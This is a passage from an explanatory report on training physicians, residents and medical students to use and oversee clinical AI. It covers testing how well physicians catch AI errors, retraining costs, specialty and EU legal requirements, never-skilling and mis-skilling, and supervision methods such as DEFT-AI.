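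The AI-assisted set has to include many AI errors, because a realistic set of 60 X-rays would contain only about three. But this makes the total score misleading. Suppose the AI reads 40 of the 60 X-rays correctly and 20 incorrectly. A physician corrects 12 of the errors and changes three of the right answers to wrong ones. The physician scores 49 out of 60, or 82%, and the AI scores 67%, so the physician seems to help a great deal.

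In practice the AI is right about 950 of every 1,000 X-rays. A physician who behaved the same way would correct 30 of its 50 errors but spoil about 71 right answers, and accuracy would fall from 95% to about 91%. The department therefore has to report errors caught and right answers spoiled separately, then recalculate the result for the AI's usual accuracy. It should also treat one physician's figures cautiously, because spoiling three of 40 right answers is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 20%. At 3%, the physician would not lower overall accuracy.

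A test will also make physicians more suspicious than usual, so they may change more right answers to wrong ones than they would on an ordinary shift. The department should compare the test results with results from cases planted in live work, when it can plant them safely.

Senior physicians should take the test too. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in Dratsch's mammogram experiment, moderately experienced readers rated 81.3% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong. They resisted wrong suggestions barely better than beginners did, so a department can't excuse people from the test after a few years in the job.

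### Teaching local failures and practising overrides

The department runs the AI on past cases with confirmed results to find its local failures. If the AI is 95% accurate, a thousand old X-rays would reveal about 50 errors. Two specialists sort these errors by type of patient, body part and image quality. A small hospital may find too few errors to see a pattern, so it would do better to pool its cases with those of similar hospitals. The company that sells the AI should also hand over the errors it already knows about.

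Old cases won't cover every rare situation. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, researchers tested 20 residents on realistic breast-imaging cases that an LLM created and experts reviewed. The researchers suggest hospitals could use this inexpensive method to see how clinicians and AI interact before using the AI with real patients. The method suits diagnosis from written information better than image reading, because the residents read descriptions of scans rather than the scans. An LLM may also write cases that are tidier than real ones.

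Physicians then practise on a mixture of right and wrong AI answers, because practising only on wrong ones would probably teach them to override the AI too often. They record their own answer, see the AI's, decide whether to change theirs, and immediately learn the correct answer. If the AI missed a hip fracture, the feedback shows the faint line in the bone and explains why thin bones make it hard to see. If the physician rejected a correct AI answer, the feedback shows what they overlooked.

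This feedback should teach more than the outcome-only feedback in Vinas and colleagues' experiments, but no trial has shown that this kind of practice makes physicians better at catching AI errors in later work.

Overriding the AI can also mean an awkward conversation. Two radiologists in Kim's study felt legally compelled to follow up marks they doubted. Physicians could therefore practise explaining an override to a colleague in two sentences and writing a short note for the record. If they say they would never dare to do this on a real shift, the hospital has to change its rules, since more training won't help.

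### Sign-off, refreshers and software changes

A physician qualifies on one tool at a time, by meeting the standard rather than attending a set number of hours. *When technology advances faster than competence* (da Silva, Cordioli and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of training for obstetrics and gynaecology. It cites research in which trainees who had to demonstrate mastery in a simulator transferred their skills to patients better, and kept them longer, than trainees who only had to complete a set number of cases. That research was about clinical skills rather than supervising AI, so it supports the method only by analogy.

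Some physicians will need 10 hours and others 30. Those who don't meet the standard should practise more and, in the meantime, have a colleague review the cases in which they use the tool. Because individual scores are so uncertain, a narrow failure should lead to another test rather than a judgment about someone's career.

A two-hour refresher every quarter could include a short test and a review of the errors the department's AI has made since the last session. No evidence shows that three months is the right interval, so the department can lengthen it if test scores hold steady and shorten it if they fall.

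A software update may remove the failures physicians have learned to expect and create new ones. If a company makes its fracture AI more sensitive, for example, the software may miss fewer hip fractures but mark more normal growth plates in children as fractures. Before switching to the new version, the department should run it on the same past cases as the old one. Physicians need only a brief notice if the errors are much the same, but new examples and a retest if they have changed. Companies can update an online LLM without the hospital noticing, so the contract should require advance warning of updates.

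### Four groups with different needs

Physicians who use an AI tool every day need the whole programme for that tool. They see its errors often enough to benefit from knowing how it tends to fail, and they are also the most likely to have become complacent.

Occasional users will forget most of a 20-hour course before they need it. A surgeon who asks an LLM about a rare drug interaction once a month needs a short session on checking sources, a card listing the tool's main failures, and the name of a colleague or pharmacist to call. An imaging AI could show five practice cases to anyone who opens it after a six-month gap. If this is impractical, the hospital can restrict the tool to regular users.

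Physicians who supervise trainees need the same skills as daily users and must also spot over-reliance in others. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, point out that trainees often know the technology better than their supervisors do, so supervisors may have to oversee tools they can't use well. Training supervisors and trainees together would help, with the trainee demonstrating the software and the supervisor questioning the medical reasoning. Supervisors should practise asking a trainee to explain a diagnosis without the AI's answer on the screen. El Tarhouny and Farghaly also want supervisors to learn the early signs of deskilling, but their paper is an opinion piece, and nobody has yet validated a list of such signs.

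Physicians whose main task is being automated need training for other work, and an AI course is no substitute. In the Swedish breast screening trial, the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. The same reduction would free nearly nine hours a week for a radiologist who spends 20 hours on screening. The radiologist might use that time to do biopsies, assess women with symptoms, or read scans of other parts of the body. Learning or relearning this work could take weeks or months of supervised practice. Checking the AI's performance is useful work too, but a department needs only a few people to do it.

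The hospital should agree on radiologists' new work before their old work disappears. Radiologists who expect to lose their jobs have little reason to help an AI succeed, or to stay long enough to cover its outages. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* (Nam, Ly and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one of 37 clinicians, managers, developers and patients mentioned job loss when asked for the biggest barrier to AI in Australian eye care. But the interviews took place in 2022 and 2023, when AI was much less capable, so this is little reassurance now.

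### What specialty bodies recommend

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) has one of the more detailed schemes for qualified physicians. Mori and colleagues developed it with a task force of 25 people, whom the society chose partly for their expertise in AI. In February 2025 the task force, its technical advisers and a larger group of members voted anonymously on six statements. All six reached the required 80% agreement in the first round.

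| Phase | What the ESGE statement asks for | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | Basic competence in standard endoscopy | 93% |
| Before adoption | A foundational understanding of AI | 90% |
| Before adoption | Courses in AI literacy, with practice on approved systems | 99% |
| Training | Awareness of biases such as automation bias and algorithm aversion | 93% |
| Training | Training not to rely exclusively on AI for decisions | 97% |
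| Use | Monitoring of quality measures such as ADR before, during and after AI is introduced | 92% |

The statement on monitoring is the most useful because a hospital can act on it immediately. Mori and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of non-randomized studies in which detection aids didn't improve detection in everyday practice, despite good results in randomized trials, so a clinic can't assume that its own endoscopists benefit. The curriculum says that clinics may consider removing an AI that has unwanted effects, and that they may need a period without it to measure endoscopists' own ability fairly.

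The statement that endoscopists should be aware of automation bias is weaker, because the Pakistani physicians' training shows that awareness may achieve little. Of the curriculum's own five suggestions for reducing automation bias, only one is training. Most are changes to the software or working conditions, such as fewer false alarms and a clearer display.

The curriculum is a sensible list of topics, but its six statements specify no number of hours, test or pass mark, so a department has to work out how to tell whether someone has learned them. The statements rest on expert opinion because the task force found no prospective studies from which to grade the evidence. Several of its members have received fees or research support from companies that make endoscopy equipment or AI.

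Radiology societies divide AI training by role. In 2025 four US-based organisations, including the Radiological Society of North America and the American College of Radiology, published a joint syllabus with separate competencies for people who use AI, buy it, advise its developers or build it. England's National Health Service made a similar division in 2022, when its training body and the NHS AI Lab described five roles, from setting policy to using AI products. They also distinguished general AI education from training on a specific product. Dividing training by role avoids teaching every physician how to build a neural network. But a physician who has learned everything on a competency list can still miss a fracture that the AI didn't mark.

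da Silva and colleagues want specialty societies to set benchmarks and help with certification. Societies are well placed to do this because they can collect difficult cases from many hospitals and see how a typical physician performs. A national certificate would go out of date quickly, though, if it covered particular software. It would make more sense for societies to certify the lasting skill, such as finding fractures without AI, and for hospitals to sign physicians off on the current tool. British physicians already have annual appraisals, which feed into a renewal of their licence to practise every five years, and could include their sign-offs there.

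### Training duties in law

The EU's AI Act has included a training duty since 2 February 2025. Article 4 originally required organisations that supply or use AI to do their best to ensure their staff had sufficient AI literacy. This applied to hospitals as "deployers", the Act's term for organisations that use AI systems.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened this duty. It came into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", considering people's experience and training, the setting, and the people on whom they will use the AI. They needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. EU lawmakers said a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and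 was a burden, especially for small companies.

AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) emphasises that training measures are still compulsory. But as of December 2026, Article 4 doesn't require a hospital to test its physicians, and a hospital could arguably comply with a course that has no effect on how many AI errors they catch. The European Commission has to publish practical examples of compliance, which may clarify expectations.

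Article 26 of the Act sets a more demanding duty for high-risk AI, requiring deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Omnibus postponed this and the other main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hospital could therefore use an older detection aid for years without having to meet this duty.

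US mammography rules show that training requirements can be much more specific. Physicians must have at least eight hours of training in a new mammographic modality, such as 3D mammography, before they interpret its images independently. They also need 15 continuing-education credits every three years. The rule on new modalities covers ways of producing images, so it doesn't apply to AI that analyses them. Regulators could write a similar rule for AI, but requiring a test would be more useful than requiring a number of hours.

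### The cost for 200 physicians

If a hospital gives 200 physicians 20 hours of training each, the training takes 4,000 hours, or about 2.2 full-time years at 1,800 working hours a year. Two-hour refreshers every quarter take another 1,600 hours a year, or about 0.9 of a full-time post. For each physician, the initial training takes about 1.1% of a year's working hours and the refreshers about 0.4% a year.

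At an assumed $150 an hour, the initial training costs $600,000 in physicians' time and the refreshers cost $240,000 a year. If physicians did all the initial training during clinic hours, at two appointments an hour, the hospital would lose 8,000 appointments.

Giving every physician the same 20 hours is a poor use of this time. The table shows another way to divide it, using assumed numbers of physicians and hours.

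| Group | Physicians | Initial hours each | Initial total | Yearly refresher total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 640 |
| Occasional users | 90 | 6 | 540 | 180 |
| Supervisors of trainees | 25 | 26 | 650 | 200 |
| Physicians moving to new work | 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | | 3,790 | 1,060 |

The initial total is close to 4,000 hours, but more than a quarter now goes to the five physicians who need new work. The refreshers take a third less time because occasional users spend only two hours a year on them.

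Preparing the test cases adds a modest amount of work. If two experts each spend five minutes on each of 120 cases, that takes 20 hours of expert time per tool, or 200 hours for ten tools. Finding the cases, confirming the diagnoses and running new software versions on them will take longer, and someone has to be responsible for this work.

Using AI may save physicians enough time to offset some of the time they spend learning to use it safely. In Kim and colleagues' study, AI saved radiologists 43 seconds per brain scan. At that rate, a radiologist would recover 20 hours of training time after about 1,700 scans, or about 84 working days at 20 scans a day. But AI doesn't always save time, so a hospital shouldn't count on recovering those hours.

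The employer should pay for most of the training because it chose the tools and benefits from any time they save. Specialty societies can share the cost of building test sets. Software companies should pay for demonstrations of their products and disclose known errors, but they shouldn't run the test, because they have little incentive to show customers how often their products mislead them. Mori and colleagues suggest that societies develop courses with industry, which is reasonable for hands-on teaching but makes an independent test more important.

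da Silva and colleagues argue that health systems have to provide the time to train, enough cases to practise on, and rewards for continuing education. If training happens in the evening, tired physicians will click through it. A hospital can first replace general online modules and some department meetings. If that isn't enough, it should reduce routine appointments that can wait, and leave emergency cover and AI-free practice alone. Training costs also continue for as long as the software keeps changing. In Nam and colleagues' interviews, three of the 37 people named training, including a persistent need to retrain, as a barrier to AI.

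A hospital that can't train 200 physicians at once can choose at random which departments go first. It can then give the trained and waiting physicians the same tests to find out whether the programme helps them catch more of the AI's errors without rejecting more of its correct answers. If the programme doesn't help, the hospital can stop before it has used all 4,000 hours.

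## How should medical school and residency change?

Retraining builds on skill that physicians already have, but medical students and residents are still acquiring theirs, and AI can now do much of the work through which earlier trainees learned. The physician Rachael Bedard describes this worry about her own students and residents in *AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, 2026). AI may well help her but harm them, because she could already diagnose patients when it arrived.

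### How trainees learn to diagnose

Suppose a resident sees a 74-year-old woman who has been confused and weak for two days. She has no fever, but her urine test is positive. The resident examines her and writes a differential diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses, with urinary infection first and stroke second. The resident commits to the infection and proposes antibiotics.

Then the laboratory reports that her blood sodium is dangerously low. Her daughter mentions that her mother started a blood-pressure tablet two weeks ago. It is a thiazide, which can lower sodium. The supervisor adds that many older women have bacteria in their urine that aren't making them ill. The resident now knows which step went wrong and will probably ask the next confused patient about new tablets. After enough cases like this, the resident has what educators call an illness script, a mental picture of how a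 disease usually presents and which findings make it less likely.

*Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes clinical competence as the product of repeated problem-solving, mental effort and corrective feedback. If an AI answers before a resident has listed the possible diagnoses, the resident loses most of that practice.

| Step | What the resident practises | What is left if the AI answers first |
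|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Deciding what to ask and examine | Much the same, unless the AI's list steers the questions |
| Writing the list | Recalling diseases that fit | Reading a list |
| Committing | Choosing one and risking being wrong | Agreeing or disagreeing |
| Getting feedback | Finding the flaw in their own reasoning | Finding out whether the AI was right |

*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* warns that a resident in this position may become very good at checking answers without learning to produce them. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) adds that the lost practice accumulates. A resident who sees five new patients a day for 200 days a year could write 1,000 lists in that year, or none if AI writes them all. Nobody knows how many lists a resident must write to become competent.

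### Never-skilling

*AI-induced never-skilling in medical education* (Ke et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2026) gives the fullest account of never-skilling, or failing to build a skill in the first place. It proposes three processes, according to *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026).

In one process, the skill never forms because the AI supplies the answer before the trainee has reasoned. The resident in the example would never learn to put low sodium on the list. Trainees may also fail to learn when to trust the AI and when to check it, which Ke and colleagues call a calibration deficit. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from an LLM. In the remaining process, metacognitive erosion, trainees'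 habit of monitoring their own reasoning weakens, and a resident who doesn't notice being unsure won't call the supervisor.

OnlineMedEd, a company that sells medical courses, reports that Ke and colleagues use the term "false proficiency" for competence that lasts only while the AI is available. A supervisor would find it hard to spot. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with an LLM had the right diagnosis among their top five 91.2% of the time, compared with 47.1% for students without one. A supervisor who saw only the LLM group's answers couldn't have told which students would have found the diagnosis without it.

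Ke and colleagues report no direct evidence from medical trainees, so Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, calls their account a risk model and a research agenda. Never-skilling is also harder to measure than deskilling. Researchers can compare an experienced endoscopist's performance with her record from before she used AI, but a trainee who has always had AI has no such record. Researchers would need to compare that trainee with others who trained without AI, and they are becoming scarce.

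### Mis-skilling

A resident who accepts one wrong answer from an AI shows automation bias. In mis-skilling, the resident learns the error and repeats it with later patients, even when the AI is off. For example, an LLM might attribute confusion to infection whenever the urine test is positive. A resident who trained with it might then give antibiotics to the next confused patient while the system is down. *AI In Dental Education* notes that learners can also pick up biased associations this way, such as those involving race or gender, and that mis-skilling can happen at any stage of training.

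Mis-skilling could be worse than never-skilling, because someone who has learned a wrong rule feels competent and sees no reason to ask for help. A whole year group may also learn the same wrong rule. If every resident in a hospital trained with the same LLM, a colleague asked for a second opinion won't catch the error.

The evidence for mis-skilling is weak too. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points to clinicians who abandoned correct judgments after wrong AI advice. That shows they accepted the AI's errors. To show that they also learned those errors, researchers would have to test them later without AI.

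A trial by Teng and colleagues has the same limitation. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 111 pre-clinical students answered 25 multiple-choice questions with no LLM, with reliable LLM explanations, or with flawed LLM explanations that sounded authoritative. The flawed explanations nearly halved accuracy, according to Sketchy, which sells software for practising clinical reasoning. Students who received them tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong. The reliable explanations produced no improvement.

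Warning students that AI makes mistakes is unlikely to prevent this. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* cites a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which standard warnings didn't meaningfully change how medical students used feedback they believed came from ChatGPT. But those students already gave the feedback unusually little weight, so the warnings could not have reduced it much further.

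### Engineers who learned with AI

The closest good experiment on never-skilling comes from software engineering. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software engineers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

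InfoQ (2026) reports that the engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while the others averaged 67%. With so few people, the real gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 percentage points. It was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an engineer most needs for checking an AI's work. The AI group wasn't significantly faster.

Shen and Tamkin think the engineers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The resident learned about thiazides in a similar way. The experiment was short, though, while a resident has years to learn and a patient who makes the lesson memorable. Everyone in the experiment also had instructions to finish as fast as they could, which may have discouraged AI users from stopping to understand the code. Shen and Tamkin did the work at Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants, so the result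 runs against the company's commercial interest.

Other trials have found that AI help during learning can either lower or raise later unaided performance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes experiments by Liu and colleagues, with 1,222 participants, in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.4 standard deviations. In a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.

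### Students tested with the AI switched off

Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues (2026) studied a field closer to medicine in *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*. They taught 82 Saudi dental students to judge the depth of tooth decay on X-rays. The students first took a test, and four weeks later they had an hour of teaching, either with ordinary X-rays or with the same X-rays shown beside a copy that an AI had marked. The next day, 79 of them took another test without AI.

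Both groups scored lower after the training. The AI-trained students fell from 30.0 to 27.7 points out of 60, and the others from 28.8 to 27.4. The researchers conclude that AI training didn't impair independent reading, but the teaching seems to have achieved nothing in either group, so the trial can't show whether AI interferes with learning. They also credit AI training with greater efficiency, because the AI group's answers were slightly closer to the right grade of decay (off by 0.90 grades on average, compared with 0.96). But both groups' errors had grown since the first test, by 0.09 grades with AI training and 0.12 without, so the difference is tiny. The AI group also finished the second test three minutes sooner, but it had been almost as far ahead before the training.

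Some trials found that AI teaches well. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a study of 12 radiology residents learning to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who trained with a computer aid scored 52, nearly the same as those taught by an expert (54) and well above those who studied alone (38). In *Effects of Generative AI–Supported Virtual Reality Dental Skill Training on Learning Performance*, 123 dental students practised procedures in virtual reality for a week. Those guided by ChatGPT scored 77 on a test of operating skill, compared with 67 for those guided by a teacher. ChatGPT couldn't perform the procedures for them, so the students still practised everything they were supposed to learn.

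The effect of using AI on the wards is harder to judge. In a study described by Ong and colleagues, Xin and colleagues followed 372 senior medical students through 12 months of supervised rotations with AI tools. Students who engaged more with AI went on to report greater AI literacy, which was associated with higher critical thinking scores. But all of these measures came from the students' own survey answers, and the links may reflect keen students doing more of everything rather than an effect of AI.

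### Answers, hints and explanations

The results of these trials may differ partly because learners asked the AI for different kinds of help. Liu and colleagues found that the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, people who asked for explanations kept their gains after the AI was removed, while people who had it write text for them did not. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of their AI group and found six ways of working.

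| How the engineers used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
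| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI, and the 12 in the top three rows averaged about 33%. The engineers chose how to use the AI, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with, so these results don't show that asking for explanations cancels the harm. The same problem affects the comparisons by Liu and by Contractor and Reyes. To settle the question, researchers would have to assign learners at random to software that gives answers or to software that gives only hints.

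Monnerat draws the same distinction for medicine, between AI that delivers a diagnosis and AI that asks questions and gives feedback. With the confused woman, the second kind would ask the resident for a list, then ask what had changed in the past month, and only then comment on what was missing. Robert Wachter suggested to the AAMC that AI tools could periodically test or coach their users. Cottingham describes a working example from the University of Cincinnati, where students had been handing in ChatGPT's text as their own reflective writing. In response, the associate dean Laurah Turner adapted an AI coach to take them through the reflection step by step.

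Software like this is promising for study and simulation. It is less likely to work on a night shift, when a resident with four patients waiting can get the answer from another app.

### When should AI enter training?

Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore, whose team wrote the *Nature Medicine* article, told Cottingham that students should show they can reason independently before they use AI as a clinical tool. They would then practise finding and correcting its errors, and only later learn to work with it on real decisions. *Flight rules for clinical AI* similarly suggests restricting trainees' access in clinical care until they have basic competence. AUPO's *Integrating AI Scribes into Medical Education* (2026) applies the same principle to software that writes up consultations. Residents would have to master note-writing before using it, because summarising a patient's case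 is part of learning to think about it.

Turner's college starts much earlier, with AI exercises from first-year science classes onwards. McGrath, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-PACE*, also want teaching about AI to begin in the first year, and compare it to teaching physical examination, which most US schools introduce within the first two months. Garvey (2025), in *Resident physicians are using health AI tools. Now what?*, thinks the debate about whether residents should use AI is effectively over, because they already do.

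A school could adopt Liu's restriction alongside everything McGrath and colleagues propose for the first year, because the restriction concerns AI that does the clinical reasoning. A first-year student can learn how LLMs go wrong and practise interviewing a simulated patient without asking an LLM for a diagnosis.

According to *No Struggle, No Doctor* (2026), Keren, Desai and West consider never-skilling (failing to develop a skill) a bigger risk than deskilling (losing one) in their 2026 *JAMA* viewpoint, *Promoting Clinical Expertise in the Age of AI*. They worry about the order of work on each patient, since a trainee who gets the answer before reasoning misses the practice. This suggests a commit-first rule, under which residents commit to their own assessment before seeing the AI's. The rule is more practical than a ban because residents have AI on their phones, but it depends on their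 honesty unless the software enforces it.

Ke and colleagues also draw on the expertise reversal effect, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* explains. Guidance that helps a beginner can become useless or distracting once the person knows the subject. Because beginners need guidance most, the effect seems to support giving them AI that teaches, such as by explaining each step of a worked example, rather than AI that gives a bare answer. It also suggests setting restrictions by topic instead of by year of training, because a third-year resident may have treated a hundred heart attacks and never seen adrenal failure.

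### Periods without AI

The Millennium Conference brought together teams from eight US medical schools in 2025. Its writing group's paper, *Tool or Teammate?* (Rodman, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), discusses creating protected spaces for practice without AI. Writing in *JAMA* in October 2026, Burk-Rafel and Wachter made a similar case for training both with and without AI, according to an AI-generated summary on the Greek news site Skai.gr (*Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, 2026).

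Some teachers have started making small changes. The AAMC reports that Rohini Ganjoo of George Washington University sometimes has students solve problems in class with their laptops closed. Youngjin Cho of the University of Georgia tells instructors to have students use their brains first and AI second.

Outages are one reason for residents to practice working without AI. *Schooled by AI* (Yousry, 2026) describes American residents on a mission trip to Uganda who lost power, and with it their AI tool. The stronger reason is that residents need this practice every day to judge what the AI tells them.

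Having residents work without AI need not harm patients. The supervisor can see the AI's answer while the resident can't, and step in if the resident misses something dangerous. For a resident who sees 1,000 new patients a year, doing this with every patient in the first month of each rotation and one in five afterwards would mean several hundred unaided lists, though no trial supports these particular numbers.

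Some people will also use AI when told not to. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the no-AI group used it anyway, and about 25% still did after more explicit instructions. Residents may follow the rules better than those participants, who were anonymous online workers, but a tired resident has more reason to cheat. Supervisors can most reliably keep work AI-free at the bedside or in conversation, where they can hear the resident's reasoning.

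### DEFT-AI, a way to supervise residents who use AI

Abdulnour and colleagues propose a method, DEFT-AI, for supervisors to use when they find out that a trainee has used AI. Its steps are diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation about AI use.

Suppose the resident had typed the 74-year-old woman's age, her confusion and the positive urine test into an LLM, which listed urinary infection first, and had then presented that diagnosis before the sodium result was back.

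**Diagnosis.** The supervisor asks the resident to reason aloud, then to say which AI they used, what they typed and whether the answer replaced their own thinking or added to it. The resident admits they had no list of possible diagnoses before opening the LLM, so the supervisor asks for one now.

**Evidence.** The supervisor asks what supports a diagnosis of infection and what counts against it. The urine test supports it, but the woman has no fever and no pain when passing urine. The supervisor also asks how the resident verified the answer. The resident hasn't opened any of the sources.

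**Feedback.** Before the supervisor comments, the resident says what they would do differently. They notice that their own assessment and the LLM's output both left out her tablets, because nobody had asked about them.

The supervisor explains why a positive urine test means little in an older woman without symptoms, and how thiazides lower sodium. The resident then adds the new tablet to the question and compares the LLM's two answers to see how much the output depends on what the user thought to include.

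**Recommendation.** They agree on how the resident will use AI next time. Abdulnour and colleagues distinguish "centaurs", who divide tasks with the AI and keep the critical decisions, from "cyborgs", who work closely with it throughout. They recommend the centaur approach for risky or uncertain tasks. The resident will therefore write the list of diagnoses alone, but may ask the LLM how quickly to raise the sodium safely, provided they check the source.

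The method is cheap and needs no new software, but it comes from a review article rather than a trial. It also starts after the AI has answered, so it can't replace the first attempt that the resident skipped. Supervisors have time for perhaps one such conversation on a ward round, so the method works best as an occasional check alongside commit-first.

It also depends on residents admitting that they used AI. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI* warns that when supervisors don't openly show how they use AI, residents use it badly and in private.

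### Teachers who know less about AI than their students

Chang and Day (2025), in *Foundations of AI in Clinical Education*, ask teachers to imagine a supervisor who sees a resident consulting his phone before presenting a complicated patient. The supervisor isn't comfortable with AI and worries that it "knows" more than she does. McGrath and colleagues report the same unease among early-career teachers, who may hesitate to enter a class that could outpace them.

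Chang and Day recommend that supervisors who know less about AI than their trainees admit it and learn with them. UCSF's *Latest Publications on AI in Medical Education* (2025) also predicts that teaching will become shared learning. The gap in AI knowledge matters less than it seems, because most DEFT-AI questions are about medicine. A supervisor who has never used an LLM can still ask a trainee what evidence counts against a diagnosis of infection.

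### Tool or team member

Rodman and colleagues report that the conference couldn't agree on whether AI is a tool or a member of the clinical team. If AI is a tool, schools teach students to operate it and read its output, as they do with an ultrasound machine. If it is more like a colleague, schools also teach students to delegate to it and supervise it. McGrath and colleagues lean towards the second view and want clinicians to assess AI output as they would a junior colleague's work. They cite a proposal to decide which tasks to entrust to an AI much as schools decide what a trainee may do unsupervised.

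Comparing an LLM to a junior colleague helps set limits on a particular task, but it can mislead trainees. A junior colleague facing a problem beyond their ability usually hesitates, and an LLM may not. Rodman and colleagues conclude that accountability, rather than what AI can do, should determine how it enters training. A resident who can't explain and defend a plan without the AI's text shouldn't propose it to the patient.

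### The calculator objection

Ong and colleagues recount that calculators did not ruin pupils' arithmetic, as teachers had feared, because schools preserved the basic skills and shifted their emphasis to higher-order reasoning. Worries about AI in medical school may seem just as unfounded in 30 years.

They also give the usual reply that AI encroaches on judgment, interpretation and communication, the skills that were supposed to be left over. An LLM also differs from a calculator in that it sometimes gives a wrong answer to a well-put question, so its user must still have the skill to notice the error. A calculator's user rarely needs to check the answer, because it is right for the sum they typed.

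Schools that adapted well to calculators still taught children to add without one. Where the comparison with AI holds, it supports protecting some time for trainees to practice without AI, rather than leaving medical training unchanged. This is roughly what Liu and the Millennium group want.

### What could leave the curriculum

Time for AI teaching and unaided practice must come from other parts of training. Schroeder (2026), in *AI is changing medicine. Medical education must change, too*, proposes less memorization and more empathy, and notes that patients of more empathetic physicians do better in some conditions. AAMC's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care* reports that at the association's annual meeting in November 2026, Wachter, Marc Triola and Karan Singhal urged schools to change quickly and focus on physicians' distinctly human skills.

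Cutting memorization wholesale is risky, because physicians reason with facts. The resident could have looked up the side effects of thiazides in seconds, but only after suspecting the tablet. A sensible test is whether a physician needs the fact to suspect that something is wrong. Common drug side effects and the signs of dangerous diseases pass this test, but the exact criteria for staging a rare cancer don't, and neither do most of the enzyme names that students learn for an exam and forget.

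Teaching communication is worthwhile because patients benefit from it, but schools shouldn't assume that AI is bad at it. Chang and Day list empathic communication and endless patience among AI's clinical strengths.

### Marking trainees with and without AI

A single mark for work done with AI can hide large differences in skill. Suppose a programme tests two residents on similar cases, first alone and then with AI, and plants 40 errors in the AI's answers over the year.

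| | Resident A | Resident B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses without AI | 80% | 55% |
| Correct diagnoses with AI | 86% | 87% |
| Planted AI errors caught | 28 of 40 | 10 of 40 |

With AI, resident B looks slightly better, but the other two rows show that B mostly copies the AI. The programme should therefore give three separate marks and require a pass in each, so that a good score with AI can't make up for poor unaided work. It should also count how often a resident rejects correct AI answers, or residents will learn to object to everything.

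A resident who catches seven of ten planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%, a range too wide to justify failing anyone. Spreading 40 errors over the year gives a much clearer result and makes the test harder to recognise.

*From authoring to editing*, a framework for trainees who use AI to write notes, has trainees rate how thoroughly they believe they caught the AI's errors, then shows them how many they actually caught. A resident who is sure they found nearly all the errors but found only half learns that they overestimate their own checking, which a lecture on AI could not show them. The comparison also tests the self-monitoring that Ke and colleagues fear trainees will lose.

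### What accreditors and examiners ask for

US medical schools have plenty of guidance on AI, but binding requirements are harder to find. AAMC's *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* sets out national competencies for safe, effective and responsible AI use from medical school onwards. Schools can build on this framework, but it doesn't require them to test anyone without AI.

In residency, educators are fitting AI into the general competencies of the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits US programmes. AAAAI's *Teaching Fellows About AI* (2026), written for allergy and immunology training, matches AI uses to those competencies and recommends DEFT-AI. The residency study that AUPO summarises also links its rules for AI note-writing to the competencies. Programmes can therefore start assessing AI use without waiting for a new rule, but this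 approach does not require them to.

The US licensing examination already tests unaided knowledge, because candidates sit it in supervised test centres. But most of its questions are multiple choice, so candidates only have to recognise the right diagnosis, which is closer to checking an AI's list than to writing one. If never-skilling is a real danger, examiners should add questions that describe a patient, such as the confused 74-year-old, and have candidates write in the answer.

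## What happens to physicians' responsibility, authority and work?

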